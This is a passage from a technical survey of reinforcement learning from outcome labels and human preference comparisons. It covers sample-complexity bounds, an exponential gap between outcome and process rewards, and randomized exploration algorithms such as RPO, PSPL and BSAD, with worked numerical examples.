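| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has always taken B at the second step, both functions predict every label exactly, and the regression may return the false one. The learner then passes rewards of 0 and 0.39 to GOLF, which keeps all value functions that fit these rewards well and follows the most optimistic one.

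Two of the four candidate value functions rank A higher than B. They predict returns of 0.40 and 0.20, and have squared Bellman errors of 0.08 and 0.04 per episode. A third ranks B higher, predicts a return of 0.59 and has an error of 0.04. So whenever GOLF keeps a function that ranks A higher, it also keeps this more optimistic third one. Once it has discarded all three, only the value function that matches the false reward remains, and this also ranks B higher. (The printed proof gives one of the errors as $0.01^2+0.28^2$. The correct figure, $0^2+0.20^2$, leads to the same conclusion.) The learner therefore never tries A and loses 0.01 in every episode.

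The optimism fails because the learner applies it only to the value function, after fixing the reward. In the joint method, the true reward and its value function predict a return of 0.40 and fit all the data. The false reward and its value function fit equally well but predict only 0.39. So once the data have ruled out the value functions that violate the Bellman equation, the learner chooses the true reward and tries A, and the label of 0.40 then contradicts the false reward.

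The example requires the regression to break ties in the worst possible way and the learner to run only its own policy. A reference policy that took A at the second step would immediately expose the false reward. Fitting the reward first may therefore work well in many environments, but it has no general guarantee.

### Extension to preferences

Chen and colleagues extend the algorithm to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model with scale $c$. The learner still runs each new policy for $h$ steps and then switches to the reference policy. It now also runs the reference policy for a full episode, and a labeller compares the first trajectory, $\tau^+$, with the reference trajectory, $\tau^-$. The objective changes in two ways.

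The logistic loss replaces the squared error. If $w$ is the predicted difference in return and $y$ is 1 when the labeller prefers $\tau^+$, each comparison contributes

$$\log\big(1+e^{cw}\big)-c\,w\,y.$$

With $c=3$ and a predicted difference of 0.5, the loss is 0.20 if the label agrees with the prediction and 1.70 if it does not.

The learner also subtracts the reference policy's estimated value from the predicted return. It estimates this value by averaging $R(\tau^-)$ over the reference trajectories it has collected. Adding 0.2 to every return raises the predicted return by 0.2 but leaves all comparisons unchanged, so without the subtraction, an optimistic learner would favour inflated reward functions that no number of labels could rule out. With the subtraction, the 0.2 appears in both terms and cancels.

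Theorem 3 gives the same rate as for outcome labels, $C_{\rm cov}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The guarantee is for expected return and allows random transitions. The learner avoids the problem of the safe and risky policies because it uses the known link to estimate the returns of individual trajectories instead of ranking policies by their win rates.

However, the $\widetilde O$ in this theorem also hides a constant that depends on $c$. The appendix gives this constant as $4e^{2c}/c^2$, which is of the same order as $1/\alpha^2$.

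| Scale $c$ | Chance of preferring the best trajectory to the worst | Hidden constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 30 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 179 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 19 million |

In the running example, the bound is thus about 7.4 billion comparisons at $c=1$ and $5\times10^{15}$ at $c=10$. The natural scale is $c=10$ if each of ten steps can earn up to 1 and the labeller follows the plain logistic curve, because rescaling the return to at most 1 then makes the scale 10. In such tasks, $c$ grows with $H$, and the hidden constant grows exponentially. Comparisons have the same rate as outcome labels only while the labeller's scale is fixed. The algorithm also always compares with the reference policy, so it cannot keep the compared returns close together by improving the opponent, as SE-POPO does.

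### A simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions

If transitions are deterministic, a value function by itself predicts the return of every trajectory, through the identity behind Exploratory Preference Optimization. The learner then needs neither a separate reward class nor $\mathcal G$. In each round it maximizes

$$\lambda\,\max_a f_1(s_1,a)-\sum_{(\tau,r)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H\big[f_h(s_h,a_h)-\max_a f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a)\big]-r\Big)^2$$

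and runs the resulting policy for one complete episode. Realizability of the value function is enough, without completeness. There is no reference policy, so the theorem also bounds the regret during learning.

Switching is unnecessary because a deterministic policy visits exactly one state and action at each step. The total reward error is then a sum of $H$ entries from a table of all reachable state-action pairs, and the proof can treat the problem as linear regression on visits. The method of Efroni and colleagues also uses visit counts, but here they appear only in the proof, and the learner can use any value functions.

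The bound is $C'_{\rm cov}\,d\,H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C'_{\rm cov}$ is the coverability from a given starting state, averaged over starting states. An extra factor of $H$ makes it larger than the bound for random transitions. This factor probably comes from the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem, since a learner that knows the transitions are deterministic can run the general algorithm if that algorithm's assumptions hold.

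He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, used the single objective to protect users' privacy. Their learner updates its policy in batches and chooses value functions at random, favoring those with higher scores, so that one user's data has little influence on what others receive. With deterministic transitions and outcome labels, its regret grows as $T^{3/5}$.

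Coverability is poor for text written token by token, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that some dependence on the coverage of complete texts is unavoidable. It considers binary strings of length $H$, a uniform reference model and a KL penalty. An algorithm that can only evaluate complete strings needs on the order of $C$ evaluations, where $C$ bounds the ratio of a string's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model. For strings of length 20, $C$ can be about a million.

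### An exponential gap between outcomes and process rewards

Outcome labels are almost as good as process rewards when coverability is low. Chen and colleagues show that this need not hold when coverability is high. Their counterexample has only two steps, and the learner knows the transitions exactly.

Take $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions such that no two have an inner product above $b=2/3$. $N$ can be about $1.5^{d/2}$, which grows exponentially with $d$. One of the vectors, $v$, is the hidden target.

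1. At the first step the learner chooses one of the vectors, $a$, and earns an average reward of $\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(\langle a,v\rangle-b,\,0)\big]$.
2. The next state is $a$ itself. Every action there earns an average reward of $\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big]$.

The inner products cancel in the sum, and the average return is

$$\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max\big(\langle a,v\rangle-b,\,0\big).$$

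This is $7/9$ if $a=v$ and $2/3$ for every other vector. The following numbers are for two dimensions, with four directions and a target in the north.

| Chosen direction | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| East | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| South | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| West | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A learner with process rewards can find the target without ever choosing it. Going east earns 0.33 at the second step, so the target has no east–west component. Going south earns 0.67, so the target is north. In general, one minus three times the second reward estimates $\langle a,v\rangle$. This makes the problem a linear bandit, and about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough.

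An outcome label gives only a noisy signal of whether the guess was right. Every wrong vector produces a success label with probability $2/3$, so trying one doesn't help locate the target among the others. The learner has to try the vectors one by one, which takes on the order of $N$ episodes. It must find the target even if an error of 0.1 is allowed, because the target is better than the wrong vectors by $1/9$.

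With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, learning takes about a million episodes with process rewards and about 640 million with outcome labels, ignoring constants. With $d=200$, it takes 4 million and $4\times10^{17}$. Comparisons do not help either, because two wrong vectors have equal returns, so under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model the label is equally likely to favor either one. Zhuo and colleagues had to hide the trajectory from the learner to prove that the sample complexity can be exponential, whereas here the learner sees every state and action.

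The function $\max(x,0)$ is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks. For a learner that observes only outcomes, the problem is a bandit whose reward is a single ReLU neuron with an offset. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that finding the global optimum of such nonlinear bandits can be intractable. Li, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, proved that the class of ReLU functions has an exponentially large eluder dimension.

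A large eluder dimension would not have been enough to prove the gap, because, as Foster and Rakhlin point out, the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic. They note that for a ReLU neuron without an offset, a different algorithm does better than the eluder dimension suggests. The offset matters because it makes the return flat everywhere except near the target.

The counterexample is consistent with the upper bound. The learner can reach $N$ different states, so $C_{\rm cov}$ is about $N$ and the general algorithm also needs exponentially many episodes. Coverability depends on how many states a policy can reach, regardless of any pattern in their rewards. A learner can exploit such a pattern with process rewards, but adding up the rewards can destroy it. The theorem therefore rules out any general guarantee based only on how simple the reward is at each step. It does not show that outcome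 labels usually require exponentially more episodes, because exact cancellation between steps is unlikely in practice.

### The 2023 claim about the cost of preferences

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their result and the counterexample are both correct, despite seeming to conflict, because they measure the complexity of different functions.

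In the counterexample, the reward at each step is an increasing or decreasing function of one inner product, with a slope between $1/3$ and $2/3$ in absolute value. The class of such functions has an eluder dimension of about $d$. If labellers compare single steps, the Preference-to-Reward interface needs a polynomial number of comparisons, and its base algorithm receives process rewards. If labellers compare whole trajectories, the relevant class is the class of returns, which has an eluder dimension of about $N$, so the bound in the theorem of Wang and colleagues is on the order of $N^2$ comparisons. The theorem also relies on the base algorithm, which now has to learn from one total per trajectory, and any such algorithm needs exponentially many episodes in this environment.

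The exponential dependence on $d$ therefore comes from summing the rewards, and it does not arise if the returns remain as simple as the rewards at each step.

Linear rewards meet this condition, so total-reward feedback has polynomial bounds in linear MDPs. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) gives the latest bound, of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt T$, which holds even if an adversary changes the losses between episodes.

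Labeling parts of a trajectory is a possible compromise. Segment totals do not improve the bounds in tabular MDPs, but in the counterexample, splitting the trajectory into two segments reveals both rewards and reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in $d$ to about $d^2$. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory of segment feedback beyond tabular MDPs, but only to linear models, where summing the rewards cannot add this kind of complexity.

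## 2023–2026: computation and the number of human comparisons

The exploration algorithm that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 needs few episodes when coverability is low, but nobody knows how to compute its policies efficiently. A guarantee for a preference-based learner can be good for one of three quantities and useless for another: the number of episodes it runs, the number of comparisons people make, and the computing time it takes to choose each policy.

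Acting at random takes almost no computation, but it needs about $10^{15}$ episodes on average to open the 50-step combination lock. In the running example of 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, dueling RL with known transitions reaches an average regret of 0.1 after about 6.5 million comparisons, but it must search about $10^{70}$ policies. Collecting 6.5 million comparisons is also far more than a project can normally manage. InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, used about 30,000 items of human feedback, according to *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024).

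### Why optimistic planning is hard to compute

An optimistic learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each policy's estimated return. For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write its choice as

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{J_{\hat\theta}(\pi)+\beta\,\big\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big\|_{V^{-1}}\Big\}.$$

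Here $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated reward weights, $\phi(\pi)$ contains the expected features of policy $\pi$, and $V$ summarizes the evidence from past comparisons. The learner will compare the new policy with $\pi'$.

Suppose a laptop conversation has two turns, the learner is unsure only how much more a question is worth than a repair, and $\pi'$ asks exactly one question. The bonus is then proportional to $|n-1|$, where $n$ is the number of questions, so it is positive if the two replies are the same type and zero if they differ. The second reply that maximizes the bonus therefore depends on the first, even if both possible first replies lead to the same state. A Bellman equation over states cannot represent this dependence. Adding the running count of questions to the state would solve the problem for one feature, but the number of possible combinations of counts grows exponentially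 with the number of features $d$.

A search that makes small improvements can also fail. Asking twice and repairing twice each have a higher bonus than any policy that differs from them in one reply, so the search can stop at whichever it reaches first, even if the other has a higher estimated return. The bonus is a convex function of how often a policy visits each state and action, so maximizing it is NP-hard in general, as with total rewards.

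Random exploration avoids this search. The learner draws one plausible value for the advantage of a question over a repair, then solves an ordinary planning problem using that value. It plans to ask twice if the value is positive and to repair twice if it is negative. Efroni and colleagues used this approach for total rewards, and Dueling Posterior Sampling used it for comparisons.

### Randomized exploration in linear MDPs

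Wu and Sun turned the idea into a polynomial-time algorithm with five steps per round and a regret bound for finite $T$. They assume a linear MDP with $d$ known features and a known link function with a positive slope.

1. The learner fits the reward weights to all past labels by maximum likelihood, using the difference in features between the compared trajectories.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have rarely covered.
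3. It works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of the next state by least squares and adds noise to this estimate too. For actions whose features it has rarely seen, it replaces the estimate with the largest possible value.
4. It runs the policy that is best for these noisy estimates, and also runs the corresponding policy from the previous round.
5. It asks for a label only if it is sufficiently uncertain about the difference in return between the two trajectories.

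Comparing each policy with the previous one simplifies the analysis, because each policy's regret just counts again in the next round. The previous policy is also independent of the current round's noise, as the proof of optimism requires. Wu and Sun think the choice matters in practice too, because many systems draw both trajectories from the same policy, and as that policy becomes more deterministic, the trajectories become too similar for a comparison to be informative.

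The learner requests a label for a pair when two independent draws of the reward weights would disagree about the difference in return by more than $\epsilon$ on average. With Gaussian noise, the average disagreement is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}\approx1.13\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted difference. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the learner requests a label whenever $s$ exceeds 0.089. It would skip a pair with a predicted difference of $0\pm0.05$ but request a label for one with $2\pm0.5$, because only the uncertainty matters.

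The theorem gives two bounds, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\lesssim \epsilon T\sqrt d+\gamma\,d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt T+\gamma^3d^{17/2}H^{11/2},\qquad \text{comparisons}\lesssim\frac{\gamma^4d^4}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$, where $B$ bounds the norm of the reward weight vector. With finitely many actions and the logistic link, the computation in each round is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. According to Wu and Sun, no earlier method had combined efficient computation with sublinear worst-case regret, even for tabular MDPs.

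In the running example, with $d=50$ and $H=10$, the last term of the regret bound is about $9\times10^{19}$ even if $\gamma$ is 1, so the bound on average regret falls to 1, a tenth of the maximum return, only after about $10^{20}$ episodes. With the logistic link and rewards of up to 1 per step, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, which multiplies this term by at least three million. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose. Their theorem shows that the number of episodes, the computation and the number of human comparisons can all be polynomial at once, but it gives no realistic estimate of the episodes needed.

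### What fewer comparisons cost

A larger threshold $\epsilon$ reduces the number of comparisons but increases regret. If $\epsilon=T^{-b}$ with $b$ at most $\tfrac12$, regret grows like $T^{1-b}$ and the number of comparisons like $T^{2b}$. The table shows this trade-off for a million rounds, ignoring factors other than these powers of $T$.

| $b$ | Total regret | Average regret | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
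| 1/6 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In each row, the average regret is 1 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Reducing it tenfold thus takes a hundred times as many comparisons, and running more episodes without comparisons does not help. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound for contextual dueling bandits which shows that no algorithm can improve these powers of $T$ in the worst case, and the same limit applies to MDPs.

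### Calling a standard solver

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues drop the assumption of linear transitions. Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), draws random reward weights as before but passes them to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The theorem assumes that this algorithm returns a policy within $1/\sqrt T$ of the best for any reward that is linear in the known features, that the true reward is linear in these features, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

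The regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For returns that differ by at most 1 and $d=50$, this is about $800\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 64 million rounds. The proof shows that each random draw is optimistic with probability at least 0.086, so optimistic draws are frequent enough to sustain exploration.

A second version of RPO does not try to limit regret during learning. It centres its random rewards on zero instead of on the current estimate, so it explores widely even if the resulting policies are bad. At the end, it averages its reward estimates and calls the solver once more. It needs about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whereas the bound for the Preference-to-Reward interface grows with $\kappa^2$.

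These bounds count the two episodes that RPO compares in each round but not the episodes that the solver runs to find its policy. In the running example, the tabular algorithm UCBVI-BF needs about $50{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ episodes per call. With $T=10{,}000$, the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so one call takes about 500 million episodes and all 10,000 calls take about $5\times10^{12}$. A solver that reused its data about the transitions would need far fewer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that "reward-free" algorithms, which explore once and can then plan for any reward, would be efficient in theory. But the solvers people use in practice do not work this way.

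### Choosing comparisons by experimental design

RPO also needs a label in every round, so training has to pause each time until a person provides one. An improved version, LRPO-OD, collects labels in batches.

1. The learner keeps its reward estimate fixed and runs many pairs of trajectories without asking for labels. In each pair, one policy comes from a new random reward and the other from the fixed estimate.
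2. When the determinant of the matrix that summarizes the feature differences has grown by a factor $1+C$, the batch is complete.
3. The learner repeatedly selects the pair whose label would increase the determinant most. It may select the same pair more than once.
4. It stops when the determinant is as large as if people had labelled every pair once, or when it has used that many labels. It then updates the reward estimate.

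People can label a whole batch in parallel. With $d=50$, $C=1$ and trajectory features of length at most 1, there are at most about 380 batches in 10,000 rounds. Batching increases the regret bound only by a constant factor.

Suppose a batch contains ten pairs of three-turn laptop conversations, and the only feature is the number of questions. The conversations differ by one question in nine of the pairs and by three in the tenth. If the determinant starts at 1, labeling every pair once raises it to $1+9\times1^2+3^2=19$. Labeling only the tenth pair, but twice, also raises it to $1+2\times3^2=19$, so the method collects two labels instead of ten.

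However, the determinant does not account for the flattening of the link. If a question is worth 3 more than a repair, the returns in the tenth pair differ by 9, so its label is almost certain in advance. For a logistic labeller, one label on a narrow pair contains about 40 times as much information as one on the wide pair. The theorem still holds because $\kappa$ allows for the worst slope, but the selected comparisons may be the least useful. The worst-case number of comparisons also stays of order $T$ for regret of order $\sqrt T$, so any saving depends on the problem.

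Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The labels came from the task's built-in reward function, and the solver was PPO, a widely used policy optimization algorithm. Each of ten runs had 30 rounds, with 30 PPO steps and five trajectory pairs per round. All versions performed about as well as PPO with the true reward, and LRPO-OD reached the highest performance with the fewest labels. RPO used at most 150 binary labels, compared with 4.9 million numerical rewards for PPO with the true reward.

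This comparison leaves out simulation. RPO took 900 PPO steps in total and probably used far more simulated experience than the baseline, which appears to have taken 50. The extra simulation is worthwhile if it takes very little compute. The test provides little evidence about exploration, because a cart that moves at random quickly encounters both upright and falling poles. The test also used no human labellers.

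### Sampling from a posterior

Thompson sampling, the method behind Dueling Posterior Sampling, also extends beyond linear models. Wu and Sun propose a version for general classes of transition models and reward functions. Each round, it samples one environment and compares that environment's best policy with the one from the previous round. It assumes a known prior and small eluder dimensions for the transitions and for differences in return. The regret bound is an average over the prior, and the trade-off between regret and the number of comparisons has the same powers of $T$ as in the linear case. In every round, the learner must update its distributions over transitions and rewards and solve a full planning problem, and no general method does this efficiently for large model classes.

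Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample value functions instead of models. A value function implies a reward for each step, namely its value there minus the expected value of the next state, and the learner uses these rewards to judge how well the function explains the labels. Their regret bound is of order

$$\kappa H\sqrt{d\,T\log N},$$

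where $d$ is a Bellman-eluder dimension and $N$ measures the size of the function class. The paper gives $\kappa=2$ for the logistic link, but for returns of up to 10 the correct value is about 22,000.

The implied rewards depend on the transition probabilities, which the main analysis assumes are known. Feng and Fu suggest estimating them from visit counts and argue that this does not change the leading term. But the learner has no counts for states and actions it has not visited, so the theorem is most safely read as a result for known transitions. The theorem also requires the function class to contain every average that the posterior might produce, and to stay closed under Bellman updates once these averages are added. Linear classes meet the first condition without growing. A finite class may have to grow, because $T$ binary labels can lead to $2^T$ different posteriors. The logarithm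 of this number is proportional to $T$, which makes the regret bound linear, as Feng and Fu acknowledge. Computing the posterior is the bottleneck, and existing approximations have no guarantee.

Developers often begin with a dataset of old comparisons and can collect only a few new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the two in a tabular MDP. The learner knows two numbers that describe the labeller. One measures how consistently the labeller chooses the better trajectory, and the other measures how closely the labeller's reward weights match the true ones. The paper's algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), uses the $N$ old comparisons to form its initial distributions. It then collects $K$ new comparisons in the same way as Dueling Posterior Sampling and outputs the best policy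 for the most probable environment.

Only the quality of the final policy counts. The bound on its shortfall is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,S^2AH^3}{K}},$$

where $\delta_2$ shrinks exponentially with $N$ if the labeller is competent. Without help from old data, the running example needs about 500,000 new comparisons to reach a shortfall of 1.

The bound seems to overstate the benefit of the old data. With a nearly perfect labeller, a hundred old comparisons make $\delta_2$ about $3\times10^{-11}$. The formula ignores which states and actions those comparisons cover, so a hundred copies of one comparison would reduce the bound as much as a hundred different ones, even though the copies provide no information about actions that neither trajectory contains. The exponential improvement is therefore credible only for datasets that cover the relevant states and actions.

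PSPL's posterior has no exact formula, because the logistic likelihood is not conjugate to the Gaussian prior. The practical version approximates a random draw from the posterior by fitting the model to a random subset of the data, keeping each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and adding noise from the prior. It had lower regret than Dueling RL and Dueling Posterior Sampling in two small environments, RiverSwim and MountainCar. But Dueling RL had no access to the old comparisons, so PSPL's advantage over it may be due at least partly to the extra data.

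Agnihotri and colleagues also applied PSPL to image generation, using a dataset of over 500,000 human preferences between images. They treated the steps that turn noise into an image as a trajectory. In sample generations over five runs, PSPL obtained higher estimated rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling. They left out Dueling RL because its confidence sets grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. This task is far larger than the tabular MDPs in the theorem, so the theorem does not explain the result.

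### Kernel MDPs

A *kernel MDP* replaces the linear MDP's finite list of features with a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, which amounts to having infinitely many features. The learner can then apply what it observes at one state-action pair to similar pairs, if the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly.

Pavlovic and colleagues obtained the first sublinear regret bound for comparisons in this setting, in May 2026. They assume a known kernel, the logistic link, states and actions that fit inside a $d$-dimensional cube, and the same reward function at every step. The regret exponent depends on the smoothness $\nu$ of the kernel relative to $d$. With $b=2\nu/d+1$, the regret is of order

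$$\kappa H^{5/2}\,T^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},$$

plus a term that grows more slowly with $T$.

| $\nu/d$ | Exponent of $T$ | Extra episodes for a tenfold lower average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.967 | $10^{30}$ times as many |
| 1 | 0.833 | 1,000,000 times |
| 2 | 0.733 | 5,600 times |
| 5 | 0.621 | 440 times |

Kernels make the proof harder because the set of value functions the learner might produce becomes more complex as data accumulate, and because the random noise that drives exploration is rougher than the functions the kernel describes. Pavlovic and colleagues show that the noise still stays close to a smooth function with high probability. To keep the estimates simple, they strengthen the regularization as $T$ grows. The best methods for visible rewards divide the space into small regions, but a learner with one label per trajectory cannot predict which regions the trajectory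 will visit.

In every round, the learner has to fit the reward to all past comparisons and solve a kernel regression for each of the $H$ steps. The running time is polynomial in the number of episodes, but solving one of these regressions directly takes about $k^3$ operations after $k$ rounds, or $10^{18}$ after a million rounds. The method also requests a label in every round.

### Dueling batches instead of estimating rewards

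All these methods infer rewards or values from the labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) use Xu and colleagues' earlier approach of dueling actions at every state, but ask the labeller to judge batches of trajectories. Their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), finds the best actions for the last step and then works backwards.

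1. For the current step, it explores without rewards so as to reach every state there as often as the environment allows.
2. In each state, a version of the dueling algorithm RUCB selects two actions. The learner takes one of them on $M$ visits and the other on the next $M$, and each time it follows the actions already found for later steps.
3. The labeller says which batch had the higher average return.
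4. When one action in every state has beaten all others with enough confidence, the algorithm moves to the previous step.

As in Sign-SZPO, comparing large batches of trajectories makes win rates agree with expected returns. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise slightly less than 1, say 0.9. Action $a_2$ always gives 1. The average return of $a_1$ is 1.81, but it wins only 10 per cent of single comparisons. In batches of seven, $a_1$ wins if at least one of its trajectories earns 10, which has probability $1-0.9^7=0.52$. With batches of 20, the probability is 0.88.

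If returns lie between 0 and $D$ and the best action in any state is better than the others by at least $\Delta$, a batch size of order $D^2/\Delta^2$ is always enough. BSAD then finds the exact best policy, with high probability, after about

$$\frac{SA^3H^3D^2}{\Delta^2p^2}$$

episodes, where $p$ is the highest achievable probability of reaching the state that is hardest to reach. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their labeller, however, never makes a mistake about which average is higher. With $D=10$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the batch size is of order 400, so one "comparison" means judging about 800 trajectories. The number of labels falls, but the amount of reading does not.

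The experiment used a two-step version of the example, with three states at the second step. As calculated, batches of two and four led to the wrong policy, and larger batches led to the right one. BSAD learned about as well as Q-learning with visible rewards. It ran in 171 milliseconds, compared with 5,898 for the Preference-to-Reward interface. The test measures the effect of batching but not the difficulty of exploration, because it has only two steps and few states. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward models may be unnecessary, but this test is too small to support that.

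### Comparing what happens after each step

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) uses comparisons to assign credit to individual steps. The learner runs a group of trajectories from the same starting state. At selected times, a judge compares every pair of trajectories that are still running and says which did better from that moment on. An action gains credit if its trajectory usually wins these comparisons.

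A trajectory may win simply because it was already in a better state. The method therefore trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the result of a comparison from the two states alone, and subtracts this prediction. If $n$ trajectories are running and $c_{ij}$ is 1, 0 or $-1$ when trajectory $i$ wins, ties or loses against $j$, the credit is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(c_{ij}-\big[2\sigma(V(s_i)-V(s_j))-1\big]\Big).$$

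Suppose one chatbot already has a useful description, another has a vague one, and the critic predicts 0.6. The credit for the first chatbot's next reply is 0.4 if that chatbot wins and $-1.6$ if it loses. The critic learns from each batch of comparisons only after the policy has used it, so the critic's predictions reduce noise without changing the average update.

Yu proves which way the policy moves on average. In deterministic environments, the optimal policy is stable and policies that can be improved are unstable. With random outcomes, the method favours actions that win more often, so it can prefer the safe policy to the risky one in the earlier example. The theory does not bound the number of episodes or comparisons.

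The effect of labelling errors depends on which labels are wrong. Random errors in a quarter of the labels halve the average update, and they made the method fail in the experiments. The same share of errors did little harm when they occurred mainly in near-ties or came from a preference for whichever option the judge saw first.

The study fixed its criteria in advance and used six environments, with at least ten runs for each main claim. Comparisons performed about as well as numerical returns at the same level of detail, and training a reward model on the same labels was no better. In a single update, each group of eight 200-step trajectories has 5,600 possible comparisons. Ten per cent of them were enough if the judge compared every pair of trajectories at a few time steps, but even 560 per group is practical only for an automatic judge. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the method still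 performed worse than PPO with numerical rewards.

In a five-run pilot, a language model judged the trajectories by a requirement that the hand-written reward omitted. All five policies met the requirement, but they completed landings far less often than policies trained with error-free comparisons. Most early attempts were failures of similar quality, and the judge could hardly tell them apart.
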